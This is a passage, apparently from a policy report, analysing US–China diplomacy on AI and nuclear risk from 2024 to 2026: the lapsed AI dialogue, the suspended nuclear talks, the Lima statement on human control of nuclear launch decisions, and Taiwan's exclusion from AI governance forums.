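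Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the indifference was sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely, and that Chinese companies had fallen behind because they lacked computing power, not by choice. If he is right, Chinese officials understood the danger but played it down in Geneva, perhaps hoping that Washington would offer them something in return for taking an interest.

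Other evidence supports him in part. In November 2023 China had signed the declaration of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and two months after the Geneva talks the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. So Chinese leaders saw some substance in the subject. But a ruling party can worry about AI that spreads forbidden opinions or puts people out of work without worrying about AI that escapes human control, and it can want to regulate AI without American advice. Sullivan's explanation, that the leaders accepted the problem but thought it distant, fits this evidence better than outright indifference or a pure bargaining tactic.

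Chinese officials remained interested in the chips after their indifference to safety had faded. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they were still eager to learn whether an AI dialogue might help ease American restrictions on technology, according to Mint's *US and China agree AI needs guardrails. Their ideas are very different*.

### The second round that never came

In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said Washington wanted the dialogue to continue and suggested that the two governments could compare how they were aligning advanced systems with human values. On 1 July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN General Assembly on helping poorer countries develop AI, after China had supported an American resolution in March. When Sullivan visited Beijing at the end of August, the Chinese side said the second round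 would take place at an appropriate time. It had not taken place when Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

Neither government announced a suspension. In July Beijing had halted talks on nuclear arms control and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not include the AI dialogue in that protest. The AI talks therefore appear to have lapsed. A column in the Jewish World Review in September 2026 called the gap "a two-year halt in official AI safety engagement", which is accurate if "halt" does not imply that one side ordered it. Beijing may still have let the talks lapse partly out of anger over Taiwan, but no participant quoted here has said so.

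The more ordinary explanations are easier to support. The first round had produced no joint statement and no agreed task for officials, so nothing required a second meeting. According to Sullivan, the Chinese side was in no hurry. The US election was also due on 5 November. A Chinese official deciding in September whether to prepare another round would have known that Chhabra and Center might both have left their posts by the end of January, and that Donald Trump, if he won, might end the talks.

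When Biden and Xi met for the last time, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they reviewed areas of cooperation since Woodside, including AI, according to the White House. On 2 December the Commerce Department issued another set of chip controls, which limited China's access to the fast memory that AI processors need.

Sullivan told Trump's incoming team that they "should really pick up that dialogue". He found them "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not particularly interested. Their attitude helps explain why nobody revived the talks in early 2025, but not why the Biden administration never got the second round it wanted, despite having eight months to hold one.

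## Nuclear talks suspended and the Lima statement, July–November 2024

Two months after the Geneva talks on AI, China publicly suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States. On 17 July 2024, a reporter from the state-run China News Service asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian about American complaints that China was avoiding a second round. Lin answered that Washington had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite repeated protests, and had done other things that harmed China's core interests. He said this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere for continuing the arms control consultations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He added that China would therefore "hold off discussion" of a new round and that the United States was fully responsible.

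Lin added that China was still willing to discuss international arms control if Washington respected China's core interests and created the "necessary conditions", which he did not specify. Earlier in the briefing he had accused the United States of trying to suppress China's semiconductor industry, but he did not mention chips when he explained the decision on nuclear talks.

Beijing had already taken countermeasures against six American military companies and five of their executives on 12 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024* (2024). Beijing did not suspend the military meetings it had restored after the Woodside summit, although every earlier round of suspensions over Taiwan had included such meetings.

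### One round in Washington

The suspended talks had consisted of a single round, held in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side, and Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side. AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024) described such talks as rare. In January 2024 a White House official publicly urged Beijing to respond to some of Washington's "more substantive ideas on risk reduction".

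The Pentagon wanted to learn from the talks where China's nuclear build-up would stop. It estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Beijing had a reason to avoid the talks whatever Washington did about Taiwan, because it has long argued that a country with a much smaller arsenal should not have to negotiate reductions alongside the two largest nuclear powers.

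The State Department spokesman Matthew Miller called the suspension "unfortunate" the same day. He said China had followed Russia's lead in claiming that "engagement on arms control can't proceed when there are other challenges", and that this approach undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely. Russia had suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, in February 2023. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) noted that the Biden administration favoured "compartmentalization", the word John Kerry had used about climate in 2021. Miller also said the United States would keep strengthening the defences of its allies and partners in the region, so Washington was not going to give up arms sales to restart the talks.

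### Whether Taiwan was the whole reason

*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists what Washington had approved for Taiwan since the November round. Washington first approved two packages of military electronics, worth $300 million and $75 million, then $300 million of F-16 parts on 5 June. On 18 June it approved $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target. In April, Congress also provided $2 billion to help Taiwan pay for weapons.

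The four packages total just over $1 billion, about a sixth of the 2008 package that led Beijing to freeze military exchanges for five months. The grievance was also not new. In August 2023, Washington offered Taiwan military financing for an arms transfer for the first time, with $80 million from a programme it normally reserves for sovereign states. Chinese officials still came to Washington that November.

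Gregory Kulacki, who covered East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament, thought the reports had oversimplified the decision. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, Kulacki (2024) pointed out that Lin had also mentioned other acts in his answer without naming them. He took these to include two administrations' treatment of China as a "strategic competitor", tariffs, limits on technology and more American military activity near the Chinese coast.

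He also thought the talks had disappointed both sides. The November round produced no joint statement. A senior American official complained that the US government had learned nothing new, and the Chinese side, in Kulacki's account, saw no sign that Washington would give up strategic competition. Four months later, unofficial experts met in the Shanghai hotel where Nixon and Zhou Enlai had signed the 1972 communiqué. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory who still advised its leaders, headed the Chinese group. The Chinese participants assured the Americans that China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan. One of them, who had attended such meetings for years, later told the Union that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. The group sent senior officials a summary of its views, and Kulacki considered it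 "highly likely" that the summary influenced the decision.

That last step is his inference, and he had no account from anyone who made the decision. Some of his evidence also points the other way. The Chinese sent seventeen people to Shanghai and insisted on a session for young scholars, which suggests they expected the subject to have a future. Strategic competition, like the arms sales, predated the November 2023 round, so it cannot explain why Beijing came in 2023 and refused in 2024. Disappointment can explain the change, because by 2024 each side knew what the other wanted from the talks.

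No second round of nuclear talks was scheduled when Lin announced the suspension. Eight months had passed since the first round, and the White House had been complaining about Beijing's silence since January. By the definitions this report uses for other dialogues, the talks had probably lapsed before Beijing suspended them. Washington had been using China's reluctance to embarrass Beijing, and the announcement let Beijing blame Washington instead by presenting that reluctance as a protest against arms sales to Taiwan. If so, a pause in arms sales would have removed the stated reason for the suspension but might not have brought the Chinese delegation back.

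### One sentence in Lima

Four months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House reported afterwards that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

Beijing published the first of these sentences in almost the same words. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the two presidents "stressed" the need for human control, where the American version has "affirmed". The readout omitted the sentence on military AI in general, which appeared about three and a half hours later in a longer statement by the ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents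 in Lima* (2024). Beijing therefore endorsed that sentence too, though less prominently.

The two countries issued no joint document. Officials had evidently settled the wording in advance, so some of them were discussing nuclear weapons while the nuclear talks were suspended. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) carried a report that China had never said this before, even on its own.

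Washington had wanted such an agreement for some time. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to join an agreement reached in Seoul, which the reporter said barred AI from nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

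*China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called the Lima statement a big victory for Biden. The statement was narrower than the American policy of 2022, however, because it left out the word "informing". It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American commitment, which Britain and France share, also covers the information on which a leader bases that decision.

### What human control leaves open

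The sentence rules out an AI system that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, including one built to retaliate automatically after an attack had killed a country's leaders. It does not cover the work before and after a launch decision. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists situational awareness, planning, force management and the execution of orders among the functions of a nuclear command system. A government could use AI in all of these and still comply with the wording agreed in Lima.

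Early warning is the most worrying case. Software reading satellite and radar data could report a missile attack that is not happening. A president may have only minutes to respond, and if he or she orders a launch, a human will still have made the decision, as the statement requires. Such an error is plausible, according to RSIS, because machines have very little data on real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an enemy might corrupt that data.

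The same goes for software that advises on how to respond. It might rank options faster than any staff officer, but officers under pressure tend to trust a machine's recommendation because it looks objective. Its speed also leaves them less time to talk to the other side. Neither government defined "human control", so approving the top option on a screen would arguably count.

After the decision to use a nuclear weapon, AI could help transmit the order or guide the weapon. A nuclear-armed underwater drone that chose its own route seems to be allowed, but one that chose its own target is harder to classify, because the Lima statement does not make clear whether the "decision to use" a weapon ends when someone launches it or when it strikes.

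Neither government offered the other any way to check. Satellites cannot show whether software is advising a general, and both countries guard their command systems more closely than almost anything else. Even an inspector allowed inside could not be sure the software would stay the same afterward. Each government therefore has to trust the other's promise not to do something that, as Sullivan acknowledged, neither was about to do. He saw no imminent risk but warned that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

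### Taiwan among the four red lines

At the meeting, Xi listed seven lessons from the previous four years. The fourth was that neither country should challenge the other's red lines, and he named four of China's: the Taiwan question, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. He called them "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. Biden's officials used "guardrails" mainly for channels that would keep a quarrel from becoming a war, while Xi used it for subjects that he thought Washington should leave alone.

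The ministry's overview traces the list to Xi's meeting with Biden in Bali in 2022. It likens the relationship to a mansion and the red lines to its foundation. Taiwan comes first in both lists. Xi also discussed it separately in Lima, saying that peace in the strait and Taiwan independence were as irreconcilable as "water and fire". He called President Lai Ching-te a separatist and asked Washington to oppose independence "unequivocally". Beijing complains about chip controls under the last item on the list, the right to development. Xi objected to the controls too, but did not single out any American act as the one that would end cooperation.

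The two accounts again differ on Biden's reply. The White House reported that he called for an end to destabilising Chinese military activity around Taiwan. The Chinese readout omits this and reports him saying that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. The American readout omits that statement, as it had after Woodside.

With Biden about to leave office, Xi was probably also addressing his successor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's Four Red Lines and Its Warning to Trump* describes the red lines as an attempt to set the terms for Donald Trump's second term. Xi restated the grievance over which his government had suspended the nuclear talks, yet at the same meeting he agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons. Neither readout makes that sentence depend on any of the red lines.

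### Why the sentence got through

The Lima statement required very little of Beijing. China did not have to say how many warheads it had or planned to build, which the Americans had wanted to learn in November 2023 and which the weaker nuclear power has most reason to hide. Sullivan drew the same distinction when a reporter asked whether arms control would follow. He said arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers ways of avoiding mistakes. But the statement would have required just as little of Beijing at Woodside, and Beijing did not agree to it there.

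Biden's approaching departure only partly explains why Xi agreed to the statement. Biden had nine weeks left, so Beijing could give him a parting success knowing that his officials would have no time to ask for inspections or a second meeting. Sullivan said he had "obviously not" received assurances that Trump would carry the agreement forward, which helps explain why nothing followed. But Biden's departure does not explain why Xi would make even a small concession to a president who could no longer give him anything in return, unless the real audience was Trump. Xi did say that he wanted to work with the incoming administration, and the statement may have been an easy way to look like a responsible partner.

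The summit setting probably mattered more. Beijing has rarely let a suspension of talks stop the leaders from meeting, and leaders need something to announce at a summit. Each side also wrote its own account, so Xi could affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons without appearing to drop his demands on Taiwan, which China's account set out at length a few paragraphs earlier. The Chinese foreign ministry's overview says he met Biden "upon request", which presents the meeting as a favour to the Americans.

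Both governments put the sentence in the paragraph on AI, next to their support for each other's UN resolutions, and it mentions neither AI nor arms control. In July Lin had suspended "consultations on arms control and non-proliferation", but neither government had suspended talks on AI, so Beijing could agree to the sentence without reversing that suspension. Sullivan could present it as progress on both AI and arms control.

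Beijing suspends talks by withdrawing its delegations and cancelling scheduled meetings. The Lima statement depended on neither, because Xi could approve it once, in a room with Biden. The statement is therefore good evidence that the two leaders can agree on a principle about AI during a dispute over Taiwan, but much weaker evidence that an AI dialogue would survive one, since officials would have to keep meeting.

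### The statement after Biden

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which took note of the Lima statement by China and the United States and urged other countries to make similar declarations. The resolution went further than the Lima statement by demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, which would include early warning. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it and China abstained.

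RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and that China's reasoning was similar. The United States and China were keeping open the uses of AI that the Lima sentence did not cover, without rejecting what they had said there. The Trump administration was also hostile to international rules on military AI generally. It voted against a broader resolution on the subject a year after the United States had supported a similar one (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

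Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that he and Xi reaffirm the Lima statement and perhaps go beyond it. They came closest to this in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or superintelligence, is the administration's term for AI. He added that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

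This covers more than the Lima statement did, but it is less formal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the meeting that included it. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", without mentioning armed forces. Bessent's two phrases also do not quite match, since an army makes many decisions that fall short of major action. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

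Trump and Xi also agreed to a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. They repeated the Reagan-era formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the declaration gave no timetable and did not mention arms reduction negotiations. During the same visit, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’*. If Washington approves a large arms package for Taiwan before officials set a date for the nuclear dialogue, Beijing can repeat the answer Lin gave in July 2024.

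## Taiwan's absence from AI summits and UN bodies, 2023–2026

Taiwan is not a UN member, so it had no vote when the General Assembly passed its resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in December 2025. It has signed none of the declarations from the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, although Taiwanese experts and at least one deputy minister have taken part in events at the later summits.

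### Four summits

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 governments as confirmed attendees, including China, Rwanda and Ukraine but not Taiwan. The list covers only those that accepted, so it does not show whether the UK invited Taiwan.

Taiwan's disputed statehood alone can't explain its absence. Britain also invited dozens of companies, universities and charities to its 2023 summit, including Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list included Nvidia, Arm, Graphcore and Samsung from the chip industry, but not TSMC or any Taiwanese university.

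South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments there, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. TSMC does not develop AI models, so it had no particular reason to sign. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union endorsed a statement. Neither Taiwan nor China endorsed it, though China had sent a delegation.

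Taiwanese officials went to Paris in February 2025, and a bulletin from the French Treasury, DG Trésor, reported in its headline that a Taiwanese delegation was present at the summit. ENS-PSL's *Yi-Jing Lin* shows that Lin Yi-jing, then deputy minister of digital affairs, appeared under his government title in the programme for a university session on AI in government. Boston Global Forum (2025), which announced an award at that session to Audrey Tang, described the session as part of the summit. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now an ambassador-at-large, also attended the summit. However, a university session is easier to open to Taiwan than a meeting of heads of government.

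In New Delhi a year later, Taiwan's representative in India, Mumin Chen, said four Taiwanese experts had come and some would speak on panels (New Kerala, *Taiwan Eyes AI Collaboration with India, Backed by Semiconductor Investments*, 2026). One Taiwanese participant, Hsia Yun of the government-funded National Institute of Cyber Security, hoped Taiwan could "participate more deeply in discussions on AI governance" (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwanese experts see model for 'sovereign AI' development in India*, 2026). The exhibition beside the summit had thirteen country pavilions, including Russia's and Tajikistan's, but none from Taiwan (Press Information Bureau, Government of India, *India, Where the AI World Assembles*, 2026).

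The British government has since said that it supports Taiwan's presence at international meetings, as a member where statehood is not required and as an observer or guest where it is. But when Lord Alton, a member of the House of Lords, asked whether it would back Taiwan's attendance at future AI summits, a minister wrote in December 2024 that attendance was up to each host.

Taiwan does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes either. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Ten members founded the network in San Francisco in November 2024 to compare their methods: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member.

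### What Resolution 2758 decided

On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. It recognised the representatives of the People's Republic of China as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, who then ruled Taiwan as president of the Republic of China. The United States had tried and failed to keep a seat for each government. The resolution does not mention Taiwan by name.

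Beijing says the resolution settled the matter completely. It argues that Taiwan is part of China, so the government that represents China at the UN also represents Taiwan, and Taiwan cannot have a separate seat. Chinese officials also cite opinions by UN lawyers that Taiwan is a province of China with no separate status. They say the island can take part in international activities only in keeping with the one-China principle.

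The United States agrees that the People's Republic holds China's seat at the UN. Since 2021, American officials have publicly argued that Beijing misuses General Assembly Resolution 2758, which they say did not determine Taiwan's status and does not stop UN agencies from working with Taiwan. This position is consistent with the US one-China policy, and Washington does not support Taiwan's membership in bodies that require statehood. Taipei goes further, arguing that the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan and therefore cannot speak for its people. The British government shares the American reading and has told Lord Alton so.

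Washington and Taipei have the stronger reading of Resolution 2758, since Beijing has to add the premise that Taiwan belongs to China. That has not helped Taiwan much. In 2007 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's office cited the resolution when it returned Taiwan's application for membership. The United States objected to the wording but did not support the application. UN staff still list the island as a province of China, and guards have turned away visitors with Taiwanese passports.

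### The UN's panel and its dialogue

World leaders agreed to create two UN bodies on AI when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in New York on 22 September 2024. The next day, Taiwan's digital minister, Huang Yen-nun, was in the same city for a ministerial meeting on AI and human rights. The host was the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online (Taiwan Today, *MODA minister deepens AI governance links with international partners*, 2024).

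The first UN body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members assess evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The secretary-general proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality. Resolution 2758 does not bar a Taiwanese scientist from serving, since members do not represent governments. But the candidate would need the approval of the General Assembly, where China has a vote and Taiwan does not. The UN would also probably count the person as Chinese, so they would take one of the two places open to Chinese nationals.

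The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments attend alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups, so an individual Taiwanese expert might be able to take part, but a Taiwanese minister could not attend as a government representative. That month, *全球AI治理 台灣不能缺席* ("Taiwan cannot be absent from global AI governance"), an editorial in Taiwan's Economic Daily News (經濟日報), complained that the world relies on Taiwan for advanced chips but might set the rules for chips, models and computing power without its full participation. It advised Taiwan to focus less on how much room the UN might give it and more on what it could contribute, such as tests of whether foreign models understand Taiwan's language and institutions, since the panel's first report had warned that current models cover only a fraction of the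 world's 7,000 languages.

### Why Beijing prefers the UN

Chinese diplomats argue, as they did at the Geneva talks in May 2024, that every country should help write rules that will affect them all, and that only the UN makes this possible. Global Times (2023) had already reported that Chinese observers considered the Bletchley agenda exclusive. The complaint has some basis, since China is not a member of the G7 or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), both of which have drawn up AI principles. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, notes from a discussion that the British research centre GovAI held before Bletchley, reports that several participants thought the summit might be a fleeting chance to include China, and that Beijing would be more likely to reject rules that Western governments had begun writing without it.

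Beijing also has reasons to favor the UN for AI governance. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and many poorer countries share China's wish for cheaper access to technology. The UN also spares Beijing from arguing over Taiwan with each summit host, since the Secretariat already treats Taiwan as Beijing wants. Washington trusts the UN much less on AI and voted in February 2026 against appointing the members of its scientific panel.

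China has since set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and which was launched there a year later. Because it is based in Shanghai, China has a say over its staff and priorities that it lacks at the UN, where it is one of 193 member states. The UN's two bodies assess and discuss AI, while Beijing has presented the new organisation as a way to cooperate on developing it too. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that some people in Washington interpreted the organisation as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, worries that this rivalry could undermine the bilateral AI dialogue.

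Separate Taiwanese membership in a Chinese-hosted organisation is hard to imagine. A Global Times commentary on the launch, *What role should Taiwan play in ensuring AI remains under human control?* (2026), instead listed roles that "the Taiwan region" should avoid, starting with that of an outpost in an American campaign to contain China's technology.

### Where Taiwan has a seat

APEC admitted Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei" in 1991, the same year as China. It calls its members "economies", which avoids the question of statehood. Of the forums covered here, APEC is the only one where Taiwanese ministers regularly discuss AI alongside both American and Chinese officials. In August 2025, Huang led a delegation to APEC's first ministerial meeting on digital policy and AI in Incheon, South Korea, and briefed officials from the 20 other members, according to Taiwan Today's *Digital Minister Huang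 attends inaugural APEC AI ministerial meeting* (2025). Digital Watch's *Taiwan deepens AI and digital ties at APEC summit* reports that the ministers issued a joint statement promoting trustworthy AI. APEC works by consensus, so the Chinese and Taiwanese delegations accepted the same text.

The APEC leaders' summit is more awkward for Taiwan, whose president does not attend and usually sends a business executive or a former official. For the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, President Lai Ching-te chose Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer. Fair Observer's *Taiwan's Fate* reports that Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung complained that Beijing had sent its invitation only by email. Taipei asked for a written guarantee of equal treatment. The Straits Times' *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026) reports that Lai then said Taiwan was participating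 on an equal basis, while China's foreign ministry said the island's representatives could attend as normal if they followed the one-China principle and APEC's memorandums. Both governments could tolerate Shih's presence because neither had to accept the other's description of it. His position gave him no place in the meeting where Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI.

Taiwan also takes part in Pax Silica, though not as a full member. The US State Department started the group in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its declaration had nine signatories at first, and Taiwan was one of five other participants, according to TAG24's *US declares Taiwan a "vital partner" as tensions simmer with China*. In March 2026 Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim said Taiwan would welcome the chance to join, according to Sean Lin's *VP Hsiao highlights Taiwan-U.S. AI collaboration*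 (2026).

The group had 24 signatories by its second summit, in Washington on 25 June. Taiwan attended without signing, according to CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026). The State Department told CNA, a Taiwanese news agency, that Taiwan's advanced manufacturing played a key role in the AI revolution, in a report carried by TechNews, *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026). Neither report explains why Taiwan was not a signatory.

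Even full membership in Pax Silica might not have given Taiwan much say over AI risks. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the June summit that the group existed to keep critical technologies "in trusted hands", Focus Taiwan reported. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Senior officials came closer to the subject of AI risk in a separate economic dialogue between Washington and Taipei, where they agreed to deepen cooperation on AI governance, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

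Taiwan has much of what a country would bring to the safety institutes' network. In Washington in September 2023, Tang, then digital minister, called for a "race to safety" and discussed ways to evaluate AI with Meta executives, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang Attends Global Emerging Technology Summit* (2023). That December the ministry opened an AI evaluation centre, which tests language models for qualities including accuracy, privacy and security. The cabinet approved a draft AI Basic Act, with safety among its principles, on 28 August 2025, according to 王 (2025), *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程*, a science council official's report on a trip to Amsterdam. The legislature passed the act that December.

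### What exclusion costs

Some researchers want governments to watch for dangerous AI projects by tracking the chips they need. Much of the information is in Taiwan. In an article summarised by La Prensa's *Inteligencia artificial*, Foreign Minister Lin wrote that the island makes advanced chips and about 90% of the world's AI servers. He was arguing that Taiwan is an indispensable partner, so the figure is probably a high estimate. TSMC knows how many processors it makes for each customer but not necessarily which data centres they end up in. Server assemblers, such as Taiwan's Foxconn, often know more about that.

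A system for tracking chips would need Taiwanese companies, but it might not need Taipei's consent. US export rules already apply to chips made in Taiwan with American technology. If Washington and Beijing agreed on checks, the United States could impose much of the agreement on TSMC through licences, and Taiwan's government would learn the terms afterwards. Taipei would lose influence over a central part of its economy. The checks might work well enough without its support, though Taiwan's government or companies could make them harder to run if they objected.

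The danger is more direct for incident reporting. A runaway AI system spreading between computer networks could damage Taiwan's hospitals and power grids within hours, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would leave Taiwan waiting for the Americans to pass on a warning. Taiwan faced a similar delay when the respiratory disease SARS arrived in March 2003. The World Health Organization took about seven weeks to send experts, and Taiwanese doctors relied on help from the US Centers for Disease Control in the meantime.

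These disadvantages are still mostly in the future, because neither the summits nor the UN bodies have agreed on compulsory checks or incident reports. Taiwan's current disadvantage is smaller and more technical. Its evaluation centre can use the methods the safety institutes publish, but its staff have no part in the network's decisions about what to test or how.

### Does leaving Taiwan out keep China in?

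China is one of the two leading developers of advanced AI, and Taiwan is not, so a summit on the dangers of AI loses more if China stays away than if Taiwan does. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts that former prime minister Liz Truss urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to the Bletchley summit. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reports Sunak's answer that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Sunak was not talking about Taiwan, but a host who accepts his reasoning and knows how Beijing treats meetings that seat Taiwan as a state has a good reason not to seat it.

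The summits only partly support this argument. China attended the Bletchley summit and signed the declaration with no Taiwanese delegation present. It also tolerated the British not inviting its officials to a public meeting there on safety and security risks, an exclusion described in an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. Taiwan was again missing from the Seoul statement, but China did not sign it. In Paris, where Taiwan had a delegation, China joined the final declaration while the United States and Britain refused, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. China also endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, where Taiwanese experts spoke on panels.

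Hosts did not need to keep Taiwanese people away to win China's signature, and leaving Taiwan off the list of governments did not guarantee it. Beijing might still have walked out if a host had seated Taiwan as a government under its own name, but no host tried. The argument that excluding Taiwan secured China's participation is weakest for the network of safety institutes. Its founders left out both Taiwan and China, though a host hoping to admit China later might still want to leave Taiwan out.

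Beijing accepts Taiwan's participation in APEC under an agreed name, and it once did the same at the World Health Assembly. Taiwan attended the assembly as "Chinese Taipei" from 2009 to 2016, under a president who accepted the 1992 Consensus, and lost its invitation in 2017, under Tsai Ing-wen. Beijing's objection therefore depends partly on who governs Taiwan, which no summit host can change. A host could offer Lai's government a seat as "Chinese Taipei" at the next AI summit, but Beijing might refuse to attend, and many of Lai's supporters would dislike the name.

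## Chinese accounts of chip controls and TSMC's move abroad, 2022–2026

Chinese officials and commentators have for years said that American chip controls and American support for Taiwan belong to a single policy of containing China. They also say that Washington is hollowing out the island's economy by drawing TSMC to Arizona, and that Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) is giving the company away. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, repeated the containment argument in 2026 when it warned Taiwan not to become an outpost of an American campaign against Chinese technology. Most of the official statements come from the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles the Chinese government's Taiwan policy, at its regular press briefings in Beijing.

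Chen Wenling, chief economist of a state-backed think tank in Beijing, made the connection more bluntly than any of the officials. In a speech in May 2022, more than four months before Washington's first sweeping chip controls, she said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She complained that the company was hurrying to move production to the United States. She was not announcing government policy, but Taiwanese readers could compare her remark with official promises of peaceful reunification.

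### Are chip controls and support for Taiwan one policy?

The Taiwan Affairs Office often comments on American technology policy. On 28 October 2026 its spokesman Chen Binhua rejected reports that TSMC had asked suppliers to look for alternatives to the mainland's rare earths, metals whose export Beijing restricts. He said the real danger to the chip industry came from those who "attempt to contain the mainland's development" (Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives*).

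A few days later his colleague Zhu Fenglian used the same language about Taipei, after Taiwan's economics ministry said it was working on limits on exports of high-end chips, including to mainland China. UDN's *台灣研議限制高階晶片輸陸* reports that Zhu replied that no blockade or containment had ever held back the mainland's progress, and that the DPP was obstructing normal business for political gain.

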